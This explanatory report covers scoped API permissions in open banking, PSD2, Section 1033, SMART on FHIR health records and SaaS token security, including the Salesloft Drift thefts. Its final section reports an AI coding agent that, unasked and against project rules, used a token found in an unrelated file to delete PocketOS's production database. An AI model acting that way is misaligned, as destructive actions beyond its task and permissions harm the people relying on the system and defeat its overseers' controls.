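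The order left the details to the banks, as Pinsent Masons' *CMA order puts onus on industry to set detail of open banking* reported. The banks paid for a new organization to write the standards, and a trustee held them to a timetable. The first standards, published in March 2017, covered data that was already public, such as branch locations and the terms of current accounts. The standards for customers' own accounts followed in July, and Open Banking Limited's *Guidelines for Read Write Participants* gives 13 January 2018 as the date by which the interfaces had to work.

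The European Union's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) took effect on the same day and covers every bank that offers payment accounts online. With the customer's consent, a licensed firm may read an account or start a payment from it, and the bank cannot require a contract first. A firm that reads accounts may use the data only for the service the customer requested.

The technical rules under PSD2, the EU's payments directive, applied from September 2019 and required third-party apps to identify themselves to the bank instead of posing as the customer. If a bank's interface fails, apps can normally fall back on the customer web pages. A regulator may exempt a bank from providing this fallback if its interface works well, which gave banks some reason to build good ones. The rules also require one very narrow permission. When a customer approves an online payment, the approval must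 apply to a specific amount and payee, and changing either cancels it.

PSD2 did not prescribe a single API, and several European industry groups wrote competing standards. The CMA's order gave the nine British banks a common standard.

### What a UK consent contains

Under Open Banking Limited's *Account and Transaction API Profile*, an app begins by registering a consent with the bank. This records the data the app wants, how far back the transactions may go and when access ends. The bank then signs the customer in and asks for approval, and the customer chooses which accounts to share. The following invented consent would suit a budgeting app:

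```json
{
  "Data": {
    "Permissions": [
      "ReadAccountsBasic",
      "ReadBalances",
      "ReadTransactionsDetail",
      "ReadTransactionsDebits"
    ],
    "ExpirationDateTime": "2027-03-31T00:00:00+00:00",
    "TransactionFromDateTime": "2026-10-01T00:00:00+00:00"
  },
  "Risk": {}
}
```

The app can see the customer's balance because the list includes `ReadBalances`. Without it, the bank would refuse a balance request even if the app could read every transaction. `ReadTransactionsDetail` adds information that the basic version leaves out, such as the merchant's name. `ReadTransactionsDebits` limits the app to money leaving the account, so it cannot see salary payments. The app cannot read transactions from before October 2026, and its access ends the following March.

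Virgin Money's *Account access consents* lists 21 permissions that an app can request, each of which lets it read everything in a group of data. According to Open Banking Limited's *Permissions & Data Clusters for AIS journeys* (2026), customer research found that grouping the data and adding a description helped people understand what they were sharing. If the standard had offered a separate permission for each field, few customers would have read the list.

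The time limit on access is weaker than it looks. At Virgin Money, access is open-ended if the app leaves the expiry date blank. Originally, customers had to sign in to their bank again every 90 days to keep an app connected. App makers complained that they lost users each time, and in 2022 the UK's financial regulator let the app ask the customer to reconfirm instead. This is easier for customers, but the check is now run by the firm that wants to keep its access.

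A payment consent is narrower still. In this shortened and invented example, a customer pays a shop £48.20:

```json
{
  "Data": {
    "Initiation": {
      "EndToEndIdentification": "ORDER-7781",
      "InstructedAmount": {
        "Amount": "48.20",
        "Currency": "GBP"
      },
      "CreditorAccount": {
        "SchemeName": "UK.OBIE.SortCodeAccountNumber",
        "Identification": "00000012345678",
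        "Name": "Example Shop Ltd"
      }
    }
  },
  "Risk": {}
}
```

After the customer approves a payment, the app submits it, and the bank rejects it if the amount or the account differs from what the customer approved. A thief who stole the app's token could at most pay the shop the £48.20 it was already due. The same approach would be a strong safeguard for an AI agent that shops for someone, but the person would have to approve every purchase at the bank.

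Variable recurring payments avoid this. The customer approves a payee once and sets a maximum for each payment and each period, and the app can then pay without asking again. The CMA's order required the nine banks to offer these payments only for "sweeping", which means moving money between a customer's own accounts. The CMA extended the deadline to July 2022, according to its *Retail banking market investigation*. The order did not require a capped consent for buying groceries, so banks would have to agree to offer one.

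Nebras' *Account Permissions in a Payment Consent*, a guide for developers in the United Arab Emirates, also uses the British names `ReadBalances` and `ReadAccountsBasic`, and shows them being sent in the detailed request format of RFC 9396.

### Costs, delays and use

The banks paid for the project themselves, whereas Google had passed much of the cost of its reviews to developers. The nine banks had to fund the standards body and build their own interfaces, and they could not charge apps for the access the order required. The CMA later reviewed the lessons of the project, which it described as involving "significant IT change across the whole banking industry", and found risks in how the standards body was governed. In 2023, the European Commission estimated that EU banks had spent about €2.2bn building their PSD2 interfaces and were spending about €280m a year to run them. The one-off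 cost comes to roughly €5 per EU resident. Both estimates cover the whole interface, and dividing access into permissions would account for only part of the cost.

Several British banks needed more time. RBS, for example, told the CMA in December 2017 that business customers on its Bankline service would not have open banking until 12 February 2018, a month late, according to the CMA's *Directions for RBS 2017* (2017). The CMA wrote to banks several times before declaring the full programme substantially complete in January 2023, five years after the interfaces were due. New financial firms had complained from the start that the remedy was too soft on the big banks, as Finextra's *CMA issues final order on Open Banking* (2017) noted.

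Use of open banking in the UK has grown steadily, reaching more than 15 million people and small businesses by July 2025. This growth doesn't show that customers gained what the CMA had hoped. The CMA's *Open banking revolution moves closer* predicted that overdraft users could save an average of £180 a year and other account holders £92. These figures covered the CMA's whole package of reforms and depended on customers acting on better information.

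The clearest gain for permissions is that millions of people can now connect an app to their bank without giving it their password. It is harder to judge how narrow that access is in practice, because an app that requests every permission still sees most of what a scraper saw, and there appear to be no public figures on how many apps request fewer. PSD2 forbids firms from accessing data they don't need for the service, but a bank has little way of knowing what an app needs.

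### Section 1033, a rule that nobody can enforce

In the United States, section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave consumers a right to their financial data, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which finished them in October 2024. According to the CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights*, banks would have to share data with firms the consumer authorised, and those firms would take on privacy obligations. A firm could collect only what it reasonably needed for the product the consumer wanted, and would need new permission every year. The rules therefore placed much of the duty to keep access narrow on the firm that received the data.

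Banking groups sued the same day. They objected to building costly interfaces they could not charge for, Columbia Gorge News reported. On 29 October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the CFPB from enforcing the rule until the bureau finished reconsidering it. By then the first deadline had moved from 1 April to 30 June 2026, according to Cooley's *Court Enjoins CFPB's Open Banking Rule Pending New Rulemaking*. The rule still exists "on paper, but not in practice", as Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026) describes it, and its deadlines no longer apply.

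The bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review on 6 August 2026, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026) reported. It was still there in October, according to *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide from Bloom Credit, which sells data-sharing software. A public comment period follows the review, so new obligations are some way off. Appeals against the court's order are on hold in the meantime.

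The text of the replacement rule was not yet public, but the CFPB's *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* lists the issues the bureau has reopened: who may act for a consumer, who pays, and the risks to security and privacy. PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* cites a law firm's report that the bureau was considering letting banks charge after a certain number of free requests. In 2025, JPMorgan proposed charging companies such as Plaid, which collect bank data for apps, and American Banker's *Court halts compliance with CFPB's final open banking rule* reported that banks had already begun charging. Two bills in New York would ban such fees in the state.

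Fees would give a bank a share of the benefit and therefore a reason to maintain a good interface without being forced to. A charge for each request would also discourage app developers from collecting data they don't use. But a large bank could set the fee high enough to keep rivals out, which is the problem the British order was meant to solve.

American banks and data companies have made considerable progress without an enforceable rule. An industry body, the Financial Data Exchange, publishes a common API, and large banks have moved much of their traffic from shared passwords to interfaces. This supports the argument for letting the market lead, though the Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* describes that debate as unresolved. But banks expected a rule for most of that time, so their progress doesn't clearly show what the market would do on its own.

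### Health-record scopes

Health-record systems get a common vocabulary from FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from the organization HL7. FHIR divides a medical record into types of item called resources. For instance, a diagnosis is a Condition and a blood-pressure reading is an Observation.

A team at Boston Children's Hospital created SMART on FHIR, which lets outside apps connect to health records. It began in 2010 with a $15m federal grant, so public money paid for early shared work here as it did for roles. SMART uses OAuth but, unlike Hardt's standard, also defines what the scopes mean. Version 1 had scopes such as `patient/Observation.read`, which opened all of a patient's observations. Version 2 allows narrower ones:

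```text
patient/Observation.rs?category=CODE-SYSTEM|vital-signs
```

| Part of the scope | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `patient/` | The app may see only the record of the patient it is serving |
| `Observation` | It may see measurements and other findings, but not diagnoses or prescriptions |
| `.rs` | It may read and search these items, but not create, change or delete them |
| Everything after the question mark | It may see only observations that carry the label "vital signs", such as pulse and blood pressure |

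In a real scope, an identifier for a published list of labels replaces CODE-SYSTEM. Without the last part, the app would see much more. In Wasatch's *Scopes Reference*, a health organization's guide for app developers, the scope `patient/Observation.rs` covers laboratory results, vital signs and social history together. With that scope, an app that plots blood pressure would also learn whether the patient smokes or drinks.

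When an app requests data outside its scope, the server can refuse the request or leave out the items the app isn't permitted to access. Frankel's *2026.1 FHIR Highlight* describes both methods in software from the health-data company InterSystems. Leaving items out spares app developers some errors, but if the server doesn't flag the omission, the app could present incomplete results as complete and mislead a doctor.

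Google found it hard to give an app access to only flight confirmations because nothing in a mailbox reliably identifies them. Hospital systems already label a blood-pressure reading as a vital sign for their own purposes, so the server can check the label. But this method can't separate records that share a label, so a scope for laboratory results covers a pregnancy test as well as a cholesterol test. Clinical notes are harder still to separate because a doctor may write anything in them, and Wasatch's guide has a single scope for notes and document attachments.

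### What American certification requires now

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health-record software. One of its criteria, (g)(10), covers the API for outside apps. ONC's *HL7 FHIR API Criterion at § 170.315(g)(10)* explains that certification is voluntary but that several government programmes refer to it. Medicare, for example, pays hospitals less if they don't use certified software. A vendor that skipped the criterion would therefore lose most of its hospital customers, which would cost it far more than adding some scopes.

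Version 1 of SMART expired for certification purposes on 1 January 2026, according to ONC's *§170.315(g)(10) Standardized API for patient and population services*. This left version 2 as the only one vendors could use for certification, as McDermott+'s *ONC Final Rule Adopts New Health IT Certification Requirements* explained when ONC adopted version 2. Certified software must now support limits by category for two types of resource, Condition and Observation. The current edition of HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which sets out how American systems should use FHIR, also requires these narrower scopes. Some vendors may not have been ready by the legal date, because ONC has issued notices that it will not fully enforce some of its certification requirements.

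Deregulation has not affected this requirement so far. In December 2025 ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would have removed 34 of its 60 certification criteria but kept (g)(10) (Drummond Group, *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*). The final version, published on 28 October 2026, was much milder (Landi, 2026, *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*). It removes 14 criteria and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*).

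Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December 2026 and the rest on 1 January 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), so the January 2026 requirements were still in force in early December. They will probably remain in force afterwards, because the proposal kept the API criterion and ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents the changes as a foundation for further FHIR-based requirements.

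Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, attributes $1.55bn of savings to the rule. The savings come from certification requirements that ONC has dropped or loosened, so we can infer little from them about the cost of narrow scopes, but they show how expensive a certification programme can become as criteria accumulate. The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of health-record software, welcomed several of the changes.

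### Are the narrow scopes in use?

No published study appears to have measured how often hospitals grant narrow scopes or how often apps request them. Indirect evidence suggests that vendors waited for the deadline to support them. HL7 published version 2 of SMART in 2021, and InterSystems added the fine-grained scopes in its first release of 2026. Medicare's Blue Button service, which lets patients share their insurance claims with apps, planned to support version 2 scopes from December 2025, according to *Coming Soon* (2025) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Two products are a small sample, but both dates fall within a few months of the requirement taking effect.

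Blue Button told developers they didn't need to do anything about the new scopes. This avoided the broken scripts that GitHub's customers had to deal with, but it also gave apps that already had broad access no new reason to give it up. ONC's rules require vendors to support narrow scopes when apps request them, but don't require apps to request them.

Patients have less control than the technology would allow. When ONC adopted version 2, it dropped a proposal to let patients restrict the use of certain data, according to McDermott Will & Emery. Vendors must be able to separate vital signs from social history, but that alone doesn't let a patient withhold either one from everyone who uses the record.

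The American health mandate has led vendors to build permissions that most of them had shown little interest in building, and any app developer can rely on finding them. If few apps use these permissions, the customers' benefit in the vendor's test will be small, and the expense may not have been worthwhile. The case for the mandate depends partly on future uses, since a hospital that wants to give an AI agent only a patient's laboratory results can now do so without waiting for its vendor.

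### Do such rules freeze a design?

Critics of mandates argue that a rule fixes today's design in place, and health care provides some evidence for this. Regulations made version 2.0 of SMART the minimum requirement for 2026, more than four years after HL7 published it, and by then Medicare was already moving to version 2.2. But ONC lets vendors certify to newer versions that it has approved. The delay also gave vendors time to change their products, which some evidently needed.

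Defenders of mandates reply that regulators left the details to others who could change them. The CMA's order required banks to produce a standard but did not specify `ReadBalances` or any other permission. Open Banking Limited could therefore revise its guidance on permissions in March 2026 without a new order.

Delegating the standards to industry has its own problems. The banks that had to open up their data also paid for the body that wrote the standards, which is why the CMA wanted a trustee and the power to issue directions. In the United States, delegation gave banks an argument in court. The Kentucky judge thought it was probably unreasonable for the CFPB to set fixed deadlines when compliance depended on industry standards that did not yet exist, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Halts Implementation of CFPB's Open Banking Rule* (2025). A regulator that leaves the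 details open to avoid the risk of freezing them may therefore be unable to enforce a deadline.

A more serious objection is that data in banking and health care is unusually uniform. Every current account has a balance and a list of payments, and a pulse is the same measurement in every hospital. Business software varies much more. GitHub's permission to create a repository has no equivalent in a payroll program, so a regulator could not write one list of permissions for both.

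This is a good argument against a single rule for all software, but a weaker one against rules for particular kinds. Invoices, payslips and calendar entries are similar across vendors, and "read invoices but don't issue them" would make sense in any accounting program. Even hospital records were in incompatible formats for decades, and HL7 spent years defining common resources before ONC required anyone to use them. A regulator that wanted shared permissions for accounting software would probably have to wait for similar work or fund it first.

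## The Drift token thefts and pressure from large buyers

Where no law requires finer permissions, customers have to persuade vendors to build them, and the largest customers have the best chance. In April 2025 the security chief of JPMorgan Chase, the biggest bank in the United States, publicly urged its software suppliers to make the connections between their products safer. Four months later, attackers exploited that kind of connection when they stole access tokens from Drift, a chat product made by the sales-software company Salesloft, and used them to copy records belonging to hundreds of companies.

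### From one GitHub account to hundreds of companies

Drift provides an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on a company's website, mainly to help the sales team. Many customers connected it to Salesforce, whose software stores a company's records of its customers, sales and support requests. Each customer approved the connection once, and Drift then kept the access tokens in its systems at AWS. A break-in at Drift could therefore expose the Salesforce data of every company that had connected it.

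According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and used the company's personal access tokens to look for passwords and keys. They then entered Drift's AWS systems and took its customers' OAuth tokens. Salesloft has not publicly explained how the attackers first got into its GitHub account.

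Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google, in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the attackers used the tokens between 8 and 18 August. The attackers exported large volumes of Salesforce records, including support cases, and searched them for passwords, AWS keys and tokens for the data-storage service Snowflake. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

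Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might have been affected. The number that lost data is probably lower, because some customers blocked the attackers. When CyberScoop published *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*, nearly 40 companies, more than 20 of them security vendors, had publicly said they were caught up in the attacks.

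One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a detailed timeline:

| August 2025 (UTC) | What the attackers did in Cloudflare's Salesforce account |
|---|---|
| 12th, 22:14 | Logged in and listed the kinds of record it held |
| 13th | Looked up how support cases were structured and ran a first broad query |
| 14th | Counted accounts, contacts and users, and checked how much data the API would release |
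| 16th | Counted the support cases |
| 17th, 11:11 to 11:15 | Copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job |

Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August. Customers sometimes paste passwords or keys into a support request, so its staff searched the stolen text and found 104 tokens for Cloudflare's own API. They replaced all of them and found no sign of misuse.

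### Would narrower or shorter-lived tokens have helped?

Salesforce customers could already limit an outside program to certain kinds of record, though not through the token's scope alone. Pylon's *What Salesforce integration architecture and permissions do you recommend?* describes how to do this for Pylon's own product. Pylon's token has a broad scope named `api`, but it can do only what the user account behind it can do, so the customer connects Pylon through a dedicated user account that can edit account and contact records but only read information about users.

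Drift's functions in Salesforce included creating and updating records of contacts and potential customers, according to the security vendor SlashID. A customer that needed only those functions could have connected Drift through a user with no access to support cases. The attackers would still have obtained names and contact details, but not the keys in the text of those cases. Customers that used Drift's chat agent for support may have had to give it more access. SlashID blames coarse scopes for the excessive permissions of many OAuth apps. In this case finer control existed, but a customer had to know about it and set up a separate user.

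The attackers also stole tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens worked only for accounts that someone had individually connected to Drift, so the attackers could not reach the rest of a company's mail. In Salesforce, by contrast, one token could give access to a whole company's support cases.

Shorter token lifetimes would have helped less. The attackers had access to Cloudflare's records for four and a half days, while a typical access token lasts an hour. But they had also stolen refresh tokens, so hourly expiry would not have ended their access. Even without refresh tokens, they could have exported the data before an access token expired, because the export took only three minutes.

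Cloudflare now replaces the credentials of its connected services every week. A weekly replacement at a random time would have had about a two-in-three chance of falling within those four and a half days. Even then, it would have shut the attackers out only if they could no longer reach the systems where Drift stored the new token.

An earlier expiry date on its Drift token would have protected Zscaler, a security company that had stopped using Drift in July for unrelated reasons. Zscaler had left the token active while it checked that nothing still depended on it, and planned to retire it by the end of August. The attackers used the token before Zscaler retired it, and took customers' contact details and the text of some support cases.

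The measure shown to work was a limit on where a token could be used. Attackers tried a stolen Drift token on the Salesforce account of Okta, which sells sign-in software, and Salesforce refused it because the request came from an unapproved internet address. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this limit the most important control in preventing a breach. Okta would like to apply it to all the software it uses, but many vendors don't offer the option.

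Okta had to do a lot of work to use the control even where it was available. It routed all its employees' connections through a private network so that they would come from known addresses. Its security chief, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop that setting up such limits can take days or weeks of testing, and that vendors could reduce this to a few clicks. Salesloft published a list of the addresses Drift used, so other customers could have set the same limit. But the limit might have failed against attackers who sent their requests from inside Drift's AWS systems, which they had already entered.

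Okta also recommends a method called DPoP, which ties a token to the program that requested it. The program has to prove that it holds a secret key, so an attacker who copies the token can't use it without copying the key too. Okta sells products that support DPoP, but the method directly addresses the weakness of bearer tokens.

After the theft, Salesforce disconnected Drift on 27 August and all other Salesloft products a day later, according to Salesforce's *Security Advisories*. Even Salesloft customers who had never used Drift lost their connection to Salesforce. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and restored it on 16 September, with privileges cut to the minimum each function needed. It also stopped using personal access tokens to reach its GitHub account.

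Salesforce maintained that the theft did not come from a flaw in its platform, which was true in the sense that its servers accepted valid tokens. Yet Salesforce was the company that could have made narrow access the default. Much of the loss fell on customers such as Cloudflare, which disconnected every outside program from Salesforce, issued new credentials and apologised to its own customers. Finer permissions would have avoided these losses, but the losses do not count towards Salesforce's *L* in the vendor's test.

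### A second theft through an AI product

A similar but smaller incident happened in 2026. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, had given an AI tool called Context.ai broad access to a Google Workspace account. In about February, password-stealing malware infected Context.ai. Trend Micro reports that attackers then used the tool's Google tokens to get into Vercel's internal systems and read the environment variables of some customers' projects. These settings, which a program reads when it starts, often include passwords and keys.

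Vercel disclosed the attack on 19 April and said it affected a limited number of customers. It later found a few more compromised accounts, and others that seemed unrelated to Context.ai, according to TechNadu's *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*.

The employee's decision exposed Vercel's customers, who had no say in it. Narrower access to the Google account would have limited what the attackers could reach. Vercel could also have prevented the connection, because Google lets its business customers block outside apps. A block protects every employee, but it stops them from trying useful tools until somebody reviews each one.

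In both thefts, people stole tokens from companies whose products happened to use AI. No AI agent made a mistake, and the thieves could have done the same to a maker of ordinary calendar software. The thefts still matter for agents because an agent that works across a company's mail, files and sales records needs tokens for all of them, which its maker has to store somewhere. They also suggest that token theft has become more common, which is one of the changes that could make finer permissions worth a vendor's money. Salesforce customers had further trouble with apps from Gainsight, which Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* discusses. In June 2026, Salesforce announced in its *Security Advisory* (2026) that it had disconnected another app, Klue Battlecards, after unusual activity that may have exposed some customers' data.

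### JPMorgan's letter to its suppliers

Patrick Opet, JPMorgan's chief information security officer, described this kind of attack before it happened, in an April 2025 open letter about software as a service (software that vendors run on their own servers and customers use over the internet). He wrote that attackers were already targeting the companies whose products connect to others, and listed poorly protected tokens among the main weaknesses.

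Opet said that vendors were putting "rapid feature development over robust security" to win market share, and that this put whole groups of customers at risk (quoted in SC Magazine UK's *JPMorgan CISO*). His argument is close to Anderson's, that buyers do not reward security they cannot measure, but Opet represents a buyer with $4 trillion in assets and a large security staff.

The Drift theft supports Opet's claim that buyers' usual checks are weak. Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, told CyberScoop that Drift had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others. A questionnaire records only what a vendor reports on one day, so a buyer can't tell from it how the vendor will store tokens next year.

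One of Opet's examples was an AI calendar tool with read-only access to a company's email. He warned that anyone who compromised the tool could read confidential messages (Birmingham, 2025, *JPMorgan Chase warns on massive martech risk via software-as-a-service*). Restricting the tool's actions alone would not help, because its access was already read-only. The company would also need to limit which messages the tool could read, or stop a stolen token from working elsewhere.

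The letter asked vendors for several things:

- Safe settings that are on by default, with controls that let customers manage their own risk.
- Continuous evidence that security measures work, in place of an annual compliance check.
- Better methods of authorising connections and detecting their misuse.
- Ways for customers to keep more control of their data, such as running the vendor's software on their own servers.

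It did not specify which permissions a product should offer. Opet also asked other customers to reject current ways of connecting products unless vendors came up with something better. That threat is hard to carry out because, as he complained, vendors often sold software only as an online service, and companies depended on a few large providers. A bank that refused those providers' terms might have no other supplier, and a vendor that knows this has less reason to give way.

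### What changed after the letter

*Third-Party Risk Alarm* (Shashoua, 2025) reports that the letter caused a stir at that spring's RSA Conference, a large security event, and well beyond it. JPMorgan could also put its demands into contracts, and its standard terms for suppliers are public. JPMorgan Chase's *Minimum Control Requirements* (2022) called for role-based access and least privilege three years before the letter. Those rules mainly govern who can reach the bank's information inside a supplier's business, so a supplier could follow them and still sell a product whose only token gave access to everything.

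JPMorgan Chase revised its supplier terms in December 2025, eight months after the letter and four after the Drift theft. Its *Supplier Minimum Control Requirements* (2025) lists the changes. Suppliers must now be able to trace every account to an individual user, keep an inventory of the components in their software and inspect traffic leaving their networks. None of the listed changes mentions OAuth tokens, scopes or AI agents. The closest is a requirement that a supplier's access policy cover "passwords and other secrets". JPMorgan may demand more in private negotiations, but it did not add a requirement for finer permissions to its standard terms, despite the letter's concern about connections.

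The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, went further in September 2025 with its SaaS Security Capability Framework, which lists security functions that vendors should let customers configure in online business software. Its sections on access management and on connections with other products are the most relevant to permissions. The framework fills the gap in JPMorgan's terms because it covers what customers can do with a product as well as how the vendor runs its own business.

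The framework is voluntary, so it will influence vendors mainly if buyers ask for it. In its changes three months later, JPMorgan named COBIT and NIST as sources of security frameworks but didn't mention this one. A common list should still make bargaining easier. A customer can point to a published requirement instead of writing its own, and a vendor can build one feature for many customers who would otherwise ask for slightly different ones. NIST's model of roles helped buyers and vendors in a similar way.

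Okta promotes another standard, IPSIE, which it is developing with other members of the OpenID Foundation. Two of its main features would have helped in August 2025. One lets products warn each other about a compromised account, and the other provides a standard way to revoke tokens everywhere at once. Both reduce the damage after someone detects a theft, but neither narrows the original access. Okta urges customers to demand IPSIE from their vendors, and it has a commercial interest in doing so because it sells the sign-in software that such products would connect to.

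Like Google, Salesforce restricted who could get access more than it narrowed the access itself. Since September 2025, users without a special permission have been able to connect to an outside app only after an administrator installs it. This makes it harder for an employee to connect a malicious or unknown app. It would not have stopped the Drift theft, in which attackers used the tokens of an app that customers had chosen, and it did not prevent the incident involving Klue, another app that customers had installed.

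In an article on managing outside suppliers, JPMorgan Chase now asks policymakers to consider "direct regulatory oversight of critical third parties" and calls for companies to share less data by default. The request for oversight is partly self-interested, because it would save the bank some of the expense of checking suppliers itself. The request also suggests that one of the world's largest software buyers does not expect purchasing power to be enough.

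### Government purchasing

The US government is an even larger buyer. Vendors generally need authorization under the FedRAMP programme to sell cloud services to federal agencies, and FedRAMP applies security controls written by NIST. For services of moderate or high sensitivity, these controls include least privilege, which NIST applies to both people and "processes acting on behalf of users", a description that fits an AI agent using an employee's account.

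The requirement does not, however, specify how finely a vendor must divide access to its API. An assessor can check that each account has only the permissions it needs, but if a product has a single permission for reading all records, a program that needs one record needs that permission. FedRAMP 20x, a faster route to authorization that began in 2025, also calls for least privilege for accounts used by programs, but leaves the vendor to decide what its tokens can be limited to.

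Two White House budget office memoranda from 2025 set rules for federal purchases of AI, but neither requires vendors to offer scoped access for agents. The April memorandum, M-25-22, deals with matters such as the government's rights over its data and the risk of depending on one vendor. The December memorandum, M-26-04, requires contract terms on the accuracy and political neutrality of language models. An agency can still require scoped access in its own contracts.

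Government pressure has changed a vendor's security features before. In 2023 hackers linked to China read the email of senior US officials. The State Department noticed because it paid Microsoft for a plan with more detailed logs, which customers on cheaper plans lacked. Within weeks of the disclosure, after discussions with the government's cybersecurity agency, Microsoft promised to give standard customers many of those logs at no extra charge. Microsoft had to give up some revenue, but it had already built the feature. Dividing an API into finer permissions is more expensive and would take a vendor longer than a few weeks.

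### Controls that cost extra

Microsoft's old pricing is common among vendors, which often reserve custom roles and audit logs (records of who did what) for their most expensive plans. GitHub sells custom repository roles only with its Enterprise plan, and Slack has limited its audit-log API in the same way. Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS case, also restricts some controls by plan. After the Drift theft, Larsen and colleagues advised victims to check Salesforce's Event Monitoring logs, but Salesforce sells most of those logs as an extra.

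The price difference can be large for a small firm. In 2025 GitHub charged $4 per user a month for its Team plan and $21 for Enterprise, so a company with 20 users would have paid $4,080 more a year to get custom roles. Enterprise includes many other features, but a company that wanted only the roles had to buy the rest too. In the invented example earlier, finer tokens saved the average customer $100 a year, far less than the upgrade would cost.

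Charging more for control can fund features that a vendor would not otherwise build (see the earlier discussion of third-class railway carriages). Vendors can also argue that large companies need these features most and ask for the most help with them. This argument is stronger for custom roles, which took O'Connor and Loomis's respondents a lot of staff time, than for read-only tokens. A ten-person firm can use a read-only token as easily as a bank can, and once the feature is built, a vendor can offer it to another customer at almost no cost.

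There is little systematic evidence on such pricing. The best-known collection, a website called The SSO Wall of Shame, lists vendors that charge much more for single sign-on, which lets employees use one company account for many products. The site collects bad examples, so it can't show how common they are. Single sign-on also controls only how people log in, not what they can do afterwards. We know from price lists that some vendors sell access controls as premium features, but not what share of vendors do so or how many small customers would use the controls if they were free.

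This pricing also limits how much other customers benefit from a large buyer's demands. If JPMorgan persuades a vendor to build narrower tokens, small customers benefit without having to ask, but only if the vendor includes those tokens in every plan. When the vendor reserves them for the top plan, the bank is protected while small customers on cheaper plans still have tokens with full access.

Small customers can ask for features themselves, usually on a public forum where others can vote for the request. In February 2026, a user of Instana, IBM's software for monitoring other programs, asked for finer-grained API tokens. IBM marked the request for future consideration but did not commit to building them. In 2022, GitHub's customers got tokens limited to one repository, but only after waiting more than two years.

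## Railway and the deleted PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. It is a small customer of Railway, which rents it servers and storage. In April 2026 an AI coding agent found an access token in a file that allowed almost any action in PocketOS's Railway account. The agent used it to delete the company's production database, the live database its customers relied on. Railway recovered the data and made such deletions reversible within a week. More than seven months later, it still offered no token limited to particular actions.

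### The deletion and the recovery

The fullest account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which he posted on X the next day. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to Friday 24 April. That afternoon an agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a test copy of the company's system. It ran in Cursor, an AI code editor, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Crane describes these steps:

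1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that login details in the test system did not match.
2. It chose to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a virtual disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It needed a token to do so, and found one in a file that had nothing to do with its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web addresses for its services.
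4. It sent one command to Railway's API, in this form:

```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "VOLUME-ID") }
```

In the real command, a string of letters and digits replaced VOLUME-ID. Nothing in it indicated whether the volume belonged to the test system or the live one. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds.

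When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. A language model writes such an explanation after the event, so it may not describe what led to the action. According to Crane, both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless somebody asked for them. Such instructions influence a model's behaviour, but they cannot block a command the way restricted permissions can.

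The backups seemed to be gone too. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups, and the newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some recent customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

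More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway had not told Crane whether it could recover the data. It could recover the data, because it also keeps "disaster backups" at another site. Four days after the deletion, Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, wrote in a company blog post, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the command had deleted the backups' records along with the volume's, so the dashboard showed the backups as unavailable.

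Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data 30 minutes after he and Crane connected, and Crane agreed (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". The recovery came about two days after the deletion, so PocketOS spent most of the outage waiting for help. Crane had contacted Cooper publicly within ten minutes and quotes an early reply from him, but neither man's account explains why the recovery started so late.

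### Did narrower tokens exist?

Crane and Railway disagree about whether customers could limit a token's permissions. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it gave the full access of an administrator account. He said customers could not restrict a token by action, environment or resource, and had been asking for scoped tokens for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but that Railway's set-up flow "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". PocketOS had ended up with the broadest kind.

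Railway groups a customer's projects into workspaces, and each project can have several environments, such as staging and production. Railway's *Public API* and Railway's *Scopes & User Consent* describe these limits:

| Type of token | By workspace | By project | By environment | By action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account token | No | No | No | No |
| Workspace token | One workspace | No | No | No |
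| Project token | One workspace | One project | One environment | No |
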